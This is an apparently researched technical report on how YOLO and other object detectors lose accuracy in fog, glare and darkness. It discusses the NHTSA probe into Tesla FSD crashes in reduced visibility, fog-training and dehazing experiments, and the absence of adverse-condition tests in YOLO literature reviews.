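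Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave the company six more weeks to answer eight requests, including those on the individual crashes, photon-counting, the radar document and changes to the system. Answers on mileage and detection distances were still due on the August date. The investigation was still open in October, when a Tesla struck a parked police car at a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California.

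The Fairfield crash shows how easily such cases can mislead. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) points out that investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active, and nobody had established that the cameras had trouble seeing. Flares and flashing lights might have confused the detector, or the detector might have worked and a later part of the system failed.

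### Nine crashes without a crash rate

The nine crashes should be compared with the distance FSD drove in glare, fog and dust, rather than with the 3.2 million vehicles. Nine crashes would mean about one every 110,000 miles if it drove one million miles in such conditions, but about one every 11 million miles if it drove 100 million. Judging FSD fairly would also require the crash rate for human drivers in the same conditions.

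The July request will not fill this gap. It covers monthly mileage from July 2024 by driving mode and vehicle model, but not by weather, so even a complete answer would give a rate for all FSD driving, not the rate in fog. The fatal crash also happened before that period.

The count of nine may also be too low. Tesla said limits in its data and labelling prevented it from consistently identifying all crashes that happened with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. Tesla has also reported crashes late. It reported the fatal crash of November 2023 seven months after it happened, and NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), from a separate audit, cites numerous Tesla reports that arrived several months or more after the crashes.

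NHTSA's investigation covers reduced visibility that the car cannot correct, such as dust or a light shining into the camera. NHTSA notes that wipers and headlights can deal with ordinary rain and darkness, so the nine crashes are not a sample of failures at night or in rain. A crash can count if FSD was engaged at any moment from 15 seconds before it began, so in some cases the driver may already have taken over.

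The sample contains only crashes and leaves out drives in the same fog on which FSD slowed down or warned the driver in time, so it cannot be used to calculate how often the warning system works. The summaries also do not show how many of the nine crashes better detection alone would have prevented, because a timely warning or an attentive driver might have prevented them too.

The case can't be used to rank YOLO against other detectors. NHTSA's documents do not describe FSD's detector as a YOLO model, and FSD's cameras, training images and tracking software all differ from those in the published tests. Researchers would need the original camera footage to find out whether a YOLO model would have detected the vehicles that FSD missed. NHTSA has requested this footage, among other material, from Tesla.

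## Experiments with training data and image cleaning

Training experiments can partly separate the effects of domain shift from those of lost information, which tests of a detector trained only on clear images cannot do. Researchers train a second copy of the detector on foggy images and run both copies on the same foggy test set. Domain shift must have caused the part of the drop in accuracy that the second copy recovers. The rest of the drop is an upper limit on the effect of missing information.

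share recovered = (fog score after fog training − fog score after clear training) / (clear score − fog score after clear training)

For the drone detector of Levy Birkental and colleagues, this share was 83% in medium fog and 21% in the thickest.

Researchers can also clean the image before running the detector, without changing the detector itself. Cleaning software works from the same foggy image, so it cannot add information about the scene. If it helps, it does so by making the image more like the ones used to train the detector.

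### How much fog to put in the training set

Pouladi, Ahsani and colleagues (2026) compared both approaches in *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog*. They trained the three smallest YOLO11 models (YOLO11n, YOLO11s and YOLO11m) to find small drones, using 80% of a collection of 5,834 photographs. They trained five versions of each model, one on clear images only and the others with 30, 50, 70 or 100% of those images replaced by foggy copies.

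The researchers generated the fog with the standard equation, using distances estimated by MiDaS. Because MiDaS gives only relative distances, they rescaled them to run from 0 to 1, so β has no unit here. The five values of β, from 0.4 to 3.6, leave 67, 45, 20, 9 and 3% of the contrast at the farthest points. The researchers chose one of these values at random for each foggy training image.

The team tested every detector on 11 versions of the same test images: the clear originals, five foggy sets, and the five foggy sets after cleaning. DehazeFormer, a transformer trained on pairs of clear and foggy pictures, did the cleaning. To measure how steady a detector was across the five fog levels, the team used the coefficient of variation (CV):

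CV = standard deviation of the five mAP scores / mean of the five mAP scores

Suppose a detector scores 0.90, 0.85, 0.70, 0.40 and 0.15 as the fog thickens. Its mean is 0.60 and its coefficient of variation (CV) is 0.47. A second detector that scores 0.90, 0.88, 0.86, 0.80 and 0.71 has a mean of 0.83 and a CV of 0.08. A low CV is only useful with a high mean, since a detector that scores 0.20 at every fog level has a CV of zero.

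For all three models, training on clear images alone gave the lowest mean in fog and the highest CV. Cleaning the test images improved both figures but left the mean below the score on clear images. Training on foggy images brought the mean much closer to that score. Most of this gain came from including any foggy images, and their exact share mattered less. In fog, the errors of the detectors trained only on clear images were mainly missed drones, so their recall fell much more than their precision.

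The study shows these means only in charts, but it gives figures for a further test on four videos from another drone collection. A tracking program called ByteTrack linked the detections from frame to frame. The score, multiple object tracking accuracy (MOTA), is one minus the number of errors divided by the number of labelled drones. Errors are misses, false alarms and cases where the tracker confuses one drone with another. The table averages the published scores over the three models and four videos:

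| Training images | Clear video | Fog, β = 1.6 | Fog, β = 1.6, cleaned | Fog, β = 3.6 | Fog, β = 3.6, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All clear | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Half foggy | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| All foggy | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

In the thickest fog, training the detector on a set in which half the images were foggy recovered about 66% of the accuracy lost to fog, while cleaning alone recovered 40%. Once the detector had trained on foggy images, cleaning the images with the thickest fog no longer helped on average.

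Training on foggy images raised accuracy on clear video in this test, mostly because of gains on two difficult videos. Even the training set with 100% foggy images included some with light fog, so detectors trained on it had also seen nearly clear images.

Four videos are too few for precise figures, and the averages hide large differences. On one video in the thickest fog, cleaning raised the score of the clear-trained YOLO11s from 0 to 0.64 but lowered that of YOLO11m from 0 to −0.58. A negative score means the detector made more errors than there were drones, so cleaning must have caused YOLO11m to make many new errors, probably false alarms.

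### Why cleaning helps less after fog training

For a detector trained only on clear images, even a poorly cleaned picture is closer to the training data than a foggy one. If the detector was trained on foggy images of drones, a foggy picture already resembles its training data. Cleaning that picture alters its edges and adds halos, which appeared in neither the clear nor the foggy training images.

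DehazeFormer's errors are large enough to matter for small drones. Pouladi and colleagues compared its output with the clear originals on another collection of images. Their figures correspond to a typical error of about 3 brightness steps out of 255 in the lightest fog and 16 in the thickest. A distant drone may differ from the sky by less than 16 steps. Measures of picture quality average over the whole image, which is mostly sky, so a picture can score well even if the cleaning has smoothed away the drone.

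### Real and artificial weather in training

Pouladi and colleagues tested only on artificial fog, but an earlier comparison, presented in 2024, tested on real bad weather. In that study, *Robust Object Detection in Challenging Weather Conditions*, Gupta, Kotlyar and colleagues trained YOLOv5-l, a large YOLOv5 model, to find vehicles and people in BDD100K images. They trained one version without images of rain, snow or fog. Training for another also included BDD100K's real bad-weather images, and training for three more included about 1,000 artificial images for each kind of weather.

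The researchers made these artificial images in three ways: with physical formulas, with an image generator, and with style transfer, which copies the look of a bad-weather photograph onto a clear one. They tested the detectors on DAWN's fog, rain and snow, and on clear images from a different collection. The table gives mAP multiplied by 100 for the versions that also trained with colour changes, blurring and blended images:

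| Weather added to training | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Average of fog, rain and snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | 51.9 | 50.6 | 48.7 | 50.4 |
| Real | 48.4 | 52.3 | 47.4 | 50.9 | 50.2 |
| Formulas | 48.3 | 51.5 | 50.7 | 49.6 | 50.6 |
| Image generator | 48.1 | 50.8 | 49.5 | 48.8 | 49.7 |
| Style transfer | 48.0 | 52.1 | 51.2 | 49.8 | 51.0 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that real all-weather images work best. Training on these images gave the best scores in fog and snow but the lowest in rain, and its average was slightly below that of training with no added weather. Style transfer had the best average, which fits the gains on corrupted images from stylised training. However, most of the differences are under two points and the paper reports only one result for each combination, so repeating the training could change the ranking.

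Ordinary changes to the training images, namely colour changes, blurring and blending, helped about as much as including bad weather did. For the version trained without bad weather, these changes raised mAP by 1.3 points in fog, 2.8 in rain and 1.5 in snow. They are also much easier to make than realistic rain.

The experiment cannot show how much of the accuracy lost to bad weather any of these changes recovered. Every version scored higher on the foggy images than on the clear ones, because the two sets come from different collections and the clear set was apparently harder.

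### Most cleaning programs made detection worse

Gupta and colleagues also ran 17 cleaning programs on the DAWN images and passed the results to a detector trained without bad weather. Fifteen of them lowered its mAP:

| Weather | Programs tested | mAP without cleaning | Worst program | Best program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 6 | 50.6 | 27.3 | 50.8 |
| Rain | 7 | 47.8 | 43.2 | 47.3 |
| Snow | 4 | 47.2 | 45.0 | 47.7 |

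A classical dehazing method called the dark channel prior shows how cleaning can go wrong. In clear outdoor photographs, nearly every small patch outside the sky contains a pixel that is almost black in at least one colour. Fog adds light to the whole patch, so the patch's darkest value indicates how much fog there is. The method uses it to estimate the transmission t:

t = 1 − 0.95 · (darkest value in the patch / A)

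The method then solves the fog equation for the clear picture. If the atmospheric light A is 200 and the darkest value in a patch is 150, the estimated transmission is 0.2875, and a pixel with a brightness of 170 becomes 200 − 30/0.2875, or about 96. This may be a good correction if fog made the patch pale, but if the patch shows a white van in clear air, the method turns the van dark grey.

Saptoto, Andono and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Weather-Adaptive Dehazing Effects on YOLOv9 Object Detection in Adverse Weather*, matched the treatment to the weather. They used the dark channel prior for fog, and for rain, sand and snow a method that strengthens contrast separately in each small tile of the picture, along with colour corrections. They trained one YOLOv9-C model on the original DAWN images and another on the treated ones. On 104 test images, mAP50 was 69.4 without treatment and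 59.2 with it:

| Class | AP50, original | AP50, treated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 71.4 | 69.2 | −2.2 |
| Bicycle | 70.0 | 20.6 | −49.4 |
| Car | 91.7 | 88.6 | −3.1 |
| Motorcycle | 66.5 | 69.8 | +3.3 |
| Bus | 61.2 | 54.0 | −7.2 |
| Truck | 55.4 | 52.6 | −2.8 |

Bicycles account for about 8 of the 10 points lost. Without them, the mean falls only from 69.2 to 66.8. The researchers suggest that treatment damages the thin edges of a bicycle frame but not the bulkier motorcycle. This would be a loss of information, because the second detector was trained on treated images, so unfamiliarity with them should not explain the drop.

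The evidence for that explanation is weak. The paper reports that the detector found two of about 60 test bicycles. But its breakdown of the 179 missed objects includes no bicycles, so the test set may have contained only a handful. The researchers also report converting the treated images to 416 × 416 pixels, while the baseline used 640 × 640. If this shrank the images, they kept only 42% of their pixels, and that loss alone could have erased thin bicycle frames.

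Precision rose from 78.8 to 84.4% and recall from 62.3 to 69.9%, although mAP fell. Saptoto and colleagues conclude that the detector found more objects but placed its boxes less accurately. But a badly placed box also counts as an error in precision and recall, so this cannot explain why both rose. The results probably differ because precision and recall were measured at a single confidence cut-off, while mAP covers all cut-offs. The researchers acknowledge that they trained each detector only once and recommend at least five runs.

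### Training and testing on the same artificial fog

A detector or cleaning program trained on synthetic fog can learn the formula that generated it. If the test images were made with the same formula, its score will overstate how well it works in real fog. *From Fog to Failure* (Kumar and Chadha, 2025) gives an unusually clear example.

In their system, a small YOLO model marks regions that may contain objects. AOD-NetX, a dehazing network, concentrates on those regions, and a large YOLO model then searches the cleaned picture. The dehazer had trained on Foggy Cityscapes, while the YOLO models had trained on COCO. The table gives mAP multiplied by 100:

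| System | Cityscapes, clear | Foggy Cityscapes | Real haze (RTTS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5x alone | 56.4 | 48.5 | 66.6 |
| YOLOv5x with AOD-NetX | 49.0 | 61.5 | 53.0 |
| YOLOv8x alone | 52.4 | 49.5 | 69.8 |
| YOLOv8x with AOD-NetX | 51.5 | 61.1 | 53.1 |

Dehazing images with AOD-NetX raised YOLOv5x's score by 13 points on Foggy Cityscapes, which has the kind of fog AOD-NetX was trained on, but lowered it by nearly 14 points on real haze.

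The gains on Foggy Cityscapes are also hard to explain. YOLOv5x scored higher on dehazed foggy pictures than on the clear originals without dehazing, although a dehazed picture cannot contain more information than the clear original. AOD-Net, the simpler network that AOD-NetX is based on, also raised the score on clear pictures from 56.4 to 68.1. It may have adjusted the contrast in a way that suited the detector, or the scoring may be flawed.

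The same caution applies to both drone studies, which also used one fog formula for training and testing.

Training on artificial fog can help with real fog. Van Lier, van Leeuwen and colleagues trained YOLOv8 with artificial haze and tested it on surveillance video of real haze (*Evaluation of Spatio-Temporal Small Object Detection in Real-World Adverse Weather Conditions*). Its mAP rose from 0.59 to 0.64, averaged over three training runs. They scored boxes at an IoU threshold of only 0.25, because a small error in position sharply lowers the IoU for tiny objects. The artificial haze was uneven and varied in density and brightness, which probably made it harder for the network to rely on a single pattern.

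### Gains in fog that cost accuracy in clear weather

A detector that improves in fog may get worse on clear days, which are usually far more common. Kumar and Chadha report that YOLOv5x with AOD-NetX does 25.68% better in fog than in clear conditions, but part of that difference comes from a drop in its score in clear conditions, from 56.4 to 49.0.

Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how often the camera meets fog. For YOLOv5x, dehazing gains 13.0 points on foggy images and costs 7.5 on clear ones. If a share p of all images is foggy, the average gain is:

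13.0 · p − 7.5 · (1 − p)

The net gain is positive only if p, the share of foggy images, is above about 37%, which is far higher than for most cameras. For YOLOv8x, the loss on clear images is only 0.9 points, so the break-even share is about 7%. Both calculations use the gain on Foggy Cityscapes. Dehazing gave no gain on RTTS, so it would not be worthwhile for real haze of that kind, however common the haze was.

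Kumar and Chadha suggest switching the dehazer on only when a separate program finds enough haze. That would protect the detector's score on clear images, as long as the program can distinguish haze from an overcast sky or a pale wall. They also suggest training the dehazer on clear and foggy images together, so that it learns to leave clear images unchanged.

Some experiments cannot show whether treatment makes detection worse in clear weather. DAWN contains only bad weather, so the YOLOv9 study by Saptoto and colleagues has no clear-weather score. Even if treatment had raised the score on DAWN, a manufacturer would not know how it affected detection on a sunny day.

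### Brightening images taken at night

Brightening a dark picture also amplifies its noise, so an object stands out from the noise no better than before. Enhancement programs therefore also smooth the picture to reduce noise, which can remove small details.

*DarkDriving* (2026) tested how well YOLO11 detects cars in real night photographs aligned with daytime photographs of the same scenes. A version trained further on the daytime images had an AP50 of only 0.166 at night. Brightening the night images with a program called SNR-Aware raised the score, so domain shift must have caused at least part of the loss.

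SNR-Aware had trained on DarkDriving's own pairs of day and night images, so this test does not show how well it would work with another camera or on other roads. It was also the only enhancement program that helped the ordinary COCO-trained YOLO11 at night. *AMIEOD* (2026), which presents another approach to low-light detection, explains that such programs often disappoint because brightened images still differ from the well-lit ones that detectors learned from, even when they look clearer to a person. Some newer systems therefore train the enhancement program and the detector together, so that the program learns to produce images that help detection.

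Detectors find objects in the dark more easily than they place exact boxes around them. *Rethinking Low-Light Image Enhancement* (2026) compared enhancement methods by running YOLOv8 on dark photographs of faces. Some methods whitened or distorted parts of the picture, which could interfere with detection. The paper's own method made more faces detectable, but every method's AP dropped substantially when the IoU threshold rose to 0.70. Reporting only mAP50, which uses a threshold of 0.50, would hide much of this drop.

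### Using several video frames

*HazyDet* (2024) describes a detector designed for haze, for use with cameras mounted on drones. The detector still missed vehicles that were heavily hidden in fog, and objects so small that their details had disappeared. More training on single pictures may not help with these, but a video can supply information that one frame lacks. For example, a distant walker may look like a bush in any one frame, but the walker's movement across the scene can distinguish the two.

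TYOLOv8, a modified YOLOv8, uses this movement. An ordinary colour picture has red, green and blue channels. TYOLOv8 replaces them with three greyscale frames taken one second apart, so it gives up colour in exchange for motion. van Lier and colleagues compared it with single-frame YOLOv8 on video from fixed surveillance cameras. The objects were mostly people, vehicles and animals, with average sizes between 12 and 19 pixels in the different sets:

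| Test video | Labelled frames | YOLOv8 | TYOLOv8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather, smallest objects | 1,046 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Wind | 99 | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| Rain | 79 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Haze | 245 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| Haze, after training with artificial haze | 245 | 0.64 | 0.80 |

TYOLOv8 did better than YOLOv8 in every condition, including wind, when moving plants might have confused it. YOLOv8 scored slightly higher in haze than in clear weather, even among objects of similar size, except those under 10 pixels. The clear videos show more varied scenes, some filmed from ground level, so these scores do not measure how much haze lowered accuracy.

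The results for the smallest objects help to distinguish domain shift from lost information. For objects under 10 pixels in haze, training with artificial haze lowered YOLOv8's score from 0.42 to 0.39 but raised TYOLOv8's from 0.66 to 0.77. A single hazy frame probably held too little information about these objects for more training to help. TYOLOv8 could detect movement across three frames, and haze training taught it to use that movement. However, the training lowered TYOLOv8's scores for objects over 20 pixels, so its overall score did not improve.

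The advantage may be smaller on a car. The surveillance cameras did not move, so most of the background stayed in the same place from frame to frame. When the camera is on a moving car, the whole scene shifts, and the software has to separate the car's motion from a pedestrian's. A pedestrian who has just stepped out from behind a van also does not appear in the earlier frames, so the detector has no movement to use.

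## What YOLO studies report, and why tests in adverse conditions are often missing

Researchers who train a detector on foggy images already consider fog important, but much YOLO research has other aims, such as shrinking a network to fit on a drone or detecting diseased leaves. These studies may never test the detector in bad conditions. Reviews of the YOLO literature are the obvious place to look for a count of studies that omit such tests.

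### Reviewers have not recorded the test conditions

*A systematic literature review of lightweight YOLO models for object detection* (Wang, 2025) covers YOLO models cut down to run on cheap or battery-powered hardware. A search of two large academic databases found 485 different papers from 2016 to the start of 2025. Two reviewers removed 138 after reading the titles, 140 after the abstracts and 104 after the full texts, which left 103. To be included, a paper had to report an experiment.

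Of the 103 papers, 61 used more than one dataset. This doesn't show how many tested a detector in bad conditions, because two datasets could both contain only sunny street scenes, while a single one such as BDD100K includes rain, snow and night. Wang calls research on robustness to changing surroundings "relatively weak" but gives no count to support this and doesn't define the changes, which could be weather, lighting or moving backgrounds.

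Two other reviews have the same gap. Badgujar, Poulose and Gan (2024), in *Agricultural Object Detection with You Look Only Once (YOLO) Algorithm*, surveyed uses in farming. Ali and Zhang (2024) surveyed YOLO in general in *The YOLO Framework*, a preprint that had not gone through peer review. All three teams listed what they looked for in each paper:

| Subject of the review | Papers found | Papers reviewed in detail | What the reviewers looked for |
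|---|---|---|---|
| Lightweight YOLO models | 485 | 103 | YOLO version, method of shrinking the network, datasets, accuracy, size, speed, hardware |
| Farming | 420 | 30 | application, source of the images, data processing, YOLO version and changes to it, combination with other algorithms |
| YOLO in general | 53,200 | 72 | network design, training, accuracy and speed measures, application |

None of the lists includes the weather, the light or the amount of occlusion in the test images. The omission is most surprising for farming, because crops grow outdoors and Badgujar and colleagues themselves warn that general-purpose detectors do poorly in complex farm scenes.

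Without a count, the claim that YOLO papers "rarely" test fog, night or occlusion can't be treated as a measured rate. Papers that omit these tests are easy to find, but they could make up 50% of all YOLO papers or 95%.

Estimating the share of YOLO papers that include tests in adverse conditions would not take an enormous effort. *YOLOv12 to Its Genesis* (Sapkota, Flores-Calero et al., 2024) reports that Google Scholar gave about 210,000 results for "YOLO" in June 2024. That is too many to read, and some probably have nothing to do with object detection, but a random sample of 200 relevant papers would be enough to estimate the share to within about 7 percentage points. Two readers would note whether each paper's test images include fog, darkness or hidden objects, and whether the paper reports a separate score for them. If a dataset has only a few night images, the overall average reveals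 little about how well the detector works at night.

### What the papers measure instead

Wang names four core measures in the literature on lightweight detectors: mAP50-95, precision, recall and the number of arithmetic operations needed to process one image. The evidence is a table of four randomly selected papers, all of which used all four measures. This is a small sample, and even if only 60% of the 103 papers used all four measures, a random draw of four papers would give the same result about one time in eight.

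The review also scored every paper on a 12-item quality checklist. One item is whether the paper used its performance measures in its experiments. Two of the four papers in the table scored zero on this item, although the table shows that they used the measures. The checklist scores are therefore too unreliable to replace a count.

A detector can have excellent results on all four measures without ever seeing fog. Wang's main case study is SS-YOLOv8n, a small detector for litter on water. One part of the network picks out edges, which the review describes as important for telling litter apart from reflections and as a source of robustness. The published comparison with six other models covers accuracy, size, computation and speed:

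| Model | mAP50 | mAP50-95 | Parameters (millions) | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 77.8 | 50.4 | 3.01 | 112.5 |
| YOLOv8s | 77.9 | 51.3 | 11.13 | 45.9 |
| SS-YOLOv8n | 79.9 | 51.0 | 0.88 | 128.9 |

These figures show that SS-YOLOv8n matches much larger models, which supports the claim that it is efficient. They don't test the claim about reflections, because they don't include separate scores for calm water and for water with strong glare.

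The lack of tests in adverse conditions matters more for lightweight models. Patel and colleagues found that small YOLO models lost far more accuracy than large ones in artificial fog and snow. Wang reports that shrinking a network by storing its numbers with fewer than 8 bits lowers AP for small objects by 4.7 to 6.2%. Fog also most affects distant objects, which are small in the image. A shrunken network might therefore lose little accuracy on clear photographs but much more in fog, and a test on clear photographs would not reveal this.

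Wang advises researchers to consider noise, occlusion and changes in lighting, but lists them as "qualitative aspects" to assess beyond the numerical measures. A paper could follow this advice by discussing robustness in a paragraph without measuring it. But Michaelis and colleagues had already measured robustness to noise in 2019, and pedestrian benchmarks had reported miss rates for occluded people for years before that.

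### COCO scores for new versions

Bad weather matters most obviously in driving. Omodaratan, Jamali and colleagues (2026) reviewed this use in *Advances in You Only Look Once (YOLO) algorithms for lane and object detection* and named adverse weather and varied lighting among the problems that YOLO has yet to overcome. But they compared six YOLO models only on COCO, which consists of everyday photographs, and KITTI, which consists of driving scenes in clear weather. YOLO11 came first on both, though these results do not show which of the six would work best in rain.

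The same review is the most direct about what researchers left out. It notes that five studies using YOLOv3 to find lanes and obstacles often overlooked how changes in brightness affect accuracy. This evidence is useful but limited to five studies of a detector from 2018.

For new versions of YOLO, the standard test is COCO. Ramos and Sappa write that developers have measured much of YOLO's progress mainly on COCO, and their summary table gives a COCO score for every version from YOLOv3 to YOLOv12. Omodaratan and colleagues list accuracy and processing time for versions up to YOLO11. The following tally combines the two tables for the largest model of each recent version. Neither review published it in this form:

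| Version | Year | COCO mAP | Milliseconds per image | Fog, night or occlusion score in either table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv9 | 2024 | 55.6 | 11.5 | none |
| YOLOv10 | 2024 | 54.4 | 10.7 | none |
| YOLO11 | 2024 | 54.7 | 11.3 | none |
| YOLOv12 | 2025 | 55.4 | not listed | none |

The last column shows only what the reviewers included. A release paper could contain a fog score that both reviews left out, so the column does not prove that the developers ran no such tests. Settling this would require checking each release paper and its official documentation.

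The COCO scores differ by only 1.2 points across the four versions. In the test by Mahin and colleagues, the medium YOLO11 model's mAP fell from 68.2 in clear daylight to 31.7 at night. The two results use different images and different versions of mAP, so they are not directly comparable, but the loss at night is clearly much larger. A buyer who chose between these versions by their COCO scores would be relying on a difference of about one point, without knowing that the score could drop by 30 points or more at night.

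Reviews disagree even on clear-weather scores. Omodaratan and colleagues give YOLOv3 a COCO mAP of 44.3 and YOLOv4 67.5, while Ramos and Sappa list 57.9 and 44.3. One likely reason is that some of these figures are mAP50 and others mAP50-95. The first review also gives a medium-sized YOLOv6 model the same size, accuracy and speed as the smallest YOLOv5, which must be a copying error. Fog scores will be even harder to compare than these scores on COCO, the most widely used benchmark, because the fog differs between papers.

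### Praise without a score

Ali and Zhang write in their abstract that YOLO "excels in challenging conditions like fog, rain, and low-light environments", but the abstract includes no numbers to support this.

"Excels" could mean that YOLO beats other detectors in adverse conditions, or that it works almost as well in them as in clear conditions. Mahin and colleagues' results support the first meaning but contradict the second. Their medium-sized YOLO models beat the other detectors in every condition, but still lost more than half of their clear-condition score at night.

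Reviewers make similar claims about occlusion. YOLO11 includes an attention module, which gives more weight to some regions of the image than to others. Wang describes this module as particularly suitable for hidden and small objects, and Omodaratan and colleagues list better accuracy on such objects among the version's features. Neither gives an occlusion score next to the claim. Developers could test whether the module helps, for example by training YOLO11 with and without it and comparing the miss rates for heavily hidden pedestrians in CityPersons.

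### Why researchers might leave the tests out

Several explanations for the missing tests are plausible, but some have stronger evidence than others. For most of them, sources document the circumstances, but their link to the missing tests is an inference.

COCO's dominance is well documented, and it probably discourages other tests, because a developer who reports a COCO score can compare it with published scores for every earlier version. Those versions may have no published fog scores, so a developer who tested in fog would have to test them all as well. Frequent releases add to the problem. Wang dates YOLOv9 to February 2024, YOLOv10 to May and YOLO11 to September, so a careful study of YOLOv9 in fog could be two versions out of date before it was published.

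Wang finds that researchers often train models on a single kind of scene, and several of the reviewed papers built their own datasets. Researchers commonly test on such a dataset by setting aside a random fifth of the images, so the test images come from the same places, cameras and weather as the training images. If all the photographs were taken on sunny afternoons, the test includes no fog or darkness.

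A random split can hide a failure even when the dataset includes some fog. Suppose a farm has 2,000 photographs with one animal in each, and 100 of them are foggy. A random fifth contains about 380 clear photographs and 20 foggy ones. If the detector finds 90% of the animals in clear air and 30% in fog, its overall recall is:

(380 × 0.90 + 20 × 0.30) / 400 = 0.87

A recall of 0.87 gives readers no reason to suspect that the detector misses most animals in fog. Scoring the 20 foggy photographs separately would reveal this, although 20 are too few for a precise figure. Random splits may be one reason such tests are missing, but this is an inference, since none of these reviews counts how many papers used random splits.

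A shortage of labelled images was a real obstacle to testing detectors on road scenes in adverse conditions, and ACDC was created partly for that reason. The shortage is a weaker excuse now that ACDC, DAWN and XWOD provide thousands of labelled images of cars and people in such conditions. But someone who detects insect pests or damaged power lines can't use those collections and would have to photograph and label the same objects in fog. For occlusion, ordinary photographs already contain many partly hidden objects, but their labels usually don't record how much of each one is hidden.

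Artificially degrading existing pictures requires no new photographs or labels, and the software already exists. Pettersen and Zhu added fog, rain and darkness with Automold, an existing image-editing library, and downloaded all four of their detectors. Limited resources can still restrict the size of a test, and they gave this as their reason for testing only 100 pictures. Their method also takes a lot of computation, because it may run each detector up to 40 times per picture in each of seven conditions, or up to 28,000 times for the 100 pictures.

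The full COCO-C benchmark is larger, with 375,000 degraded images, but YOLO is fast. Omodaratan and colleagues list 4.7 milliseconds per image for the medium YOLO11 model. At that speed, the network would need:

375,000 × 0.0047 s = 1,763 s, or about 29 minutes

Loading and degrading the images for a corruption test takes extra time, perhaps more than the detection itself, but the test is still small compared with training. COCO has about 118,000 training images, so 100 passes process about 11.8 million images, and each takes more computation in training than in testing. The work involved therefore does little to explain why a team that trained a new YOLO version on COCO would skip a corruption test. It better explains the absence of tests in real fog, because someone has to wait for the weather, film in it and label the results.

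Pettersen and Zhu write that there is no standard way to measure a detector's robustness and find the conditions in which it is safe, and that mAP on ordinary images does not show how it performs in adverse conditions. They add that few of the testing requirements proposed by governments set numerical performance levels for different conditions.

However, COCO-C has had fixed rules since 2019, so developers could have compared corruption scores if they wanted to. Pettersen and Zhu object that such benchmarks use only a handful of fixed severities, which cannot locate the point at which a detector becomes unsafe. That is fair, but a buyer would still learn more from an imperfect standard test than from no test. The lack of a protocol better explains the missing results on real fog or occlusion, since datasets define both in incompatible ways.

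Authors may skip adverse tests partly because referees, the researchers who assess papers for journals and conferences, seldom ask for them. The evidence for this is indirect, because it comes from one review team's quality checklist rather than from referees. Wang's checklist covers public datasets, comparisons with other methods and suitable measures, but not robustness, so a paper could get full marks with no adverse test. Some conferences publish their referees' reports, and searching those for requests about weather, lighting or occlusion would give much better evidence.

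Some fog tests may be missing because authors ran them, disliked the results and left them out. None of the reviews offers evidence of this, and the incentive is weaker than it looks. A paper on a modified YOLO usually has to show that the new model beats the original. If both lose half of their accuracy in fog but the new model stays ahead, the test still supports the paper's case. Authors would have a reason to omit it only if the new model lost its advantage. Anyone could look for such cases by downloading models from papers without fog tests and comparing them with the original YOLO in fog.

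### Papers that do test fog and darkness

A number of YOLO studies do address adverse conditions. Omodaratan and colleagues cite one that used YOLOv3 to detect wrong-way vehicles in various weather and lighting, another that trained YOLOv5 for several kinds of weather, and two modified YOLO models from 2024 designed for adverse weather. FogGuard and D-YOLO are further examples.

How common tests in adverse conditions appear to be depends heavily on the search terms used. A search for "YOLO" and "fog" will return mostly papers that test fog, while a search for "lightweight YOLO" will return mostly papers about size and speed. A fair count requires sampling from YOLO papers in general and reporting specialised weather papers separately.

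Papers that target bad weather can also leave out the figure a user needs, which is how much accuracy the detector still loses in those conditions. Wang's review describes a YOLOv8 system by Vinoth and Sasikumar for cars and security cameras, tested on rainy, foggy and night scenes. The review reports four times faster processing and a "significant" improvement in mAP, but gives no scores. A method that raised mAP in fog from 50 to 55 would recover five-sixths of the loss if the detector scored 56 in clear air, but only one-sixth if it scored 80.

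### What a paper would need to report

A short table of results and a few details about the test would let readers check how much accuracy a detector loses:

| What the authors report | What a reader can check |
|---|---|
| The exact model and size, and the share of training images with fog, darkness or hidden objects | Whether these conditions were new to the detector |
| How they separated training from test images, preferably by place and day | Whether the test contains near-copies of training images |
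| A clear score for the same classes, camera and kind of scene | How much of the difference comes from the bad conditions |
| A score and the number of objects for each class in each condition | Whether a few rare objects determine the average |
| Visibility in metres and distance to the objects, or the software and settings for artificial fog | Whether two papers tested similar fog |
| Scores for visible, partly hidden and heavily hidden objects, with the limits of each group | Whether easy objects conceal a failure on hidden ones |
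| mAP50 and mAP50-95, plus misses and false alarms at the confidence cut-off used in practice | Whether the detector fails to find objects, places boxes badly or loses confidence |
| Results from several training runs | Whether a difference between two models could be chance |
| Speed with any image cleaning included, and the hardware, software, image size and batch size | Whether the whole system is fast enough |

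Wang recommends reporting hardware, software, image size and batch size (the number of images processed together), because speeds are hard to compare without them. Studies that test detectors in fog should also report its density, because their results are hard to compare without it.

Tests may need more objects than many authors expect. Suppose a detector misses 10% of pedestrians in clear air and 15% in fog. A test needs roughly 700 pedestrians in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference by the usual statistical standard. It needs more if many of them are the same person in successive video frames. A test with 50 pedestrians in fog could easily show no loss, and its authors might wrongly conclude that fog does no harm.

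Authors could also publish the detector's raw output, with the class and confidence of every box, including those with low confidence. Readers could then recalculate the scores without the rare classes or with another cut-off, which would settle doubts such as the one about DETR's collapse in artificial haze.
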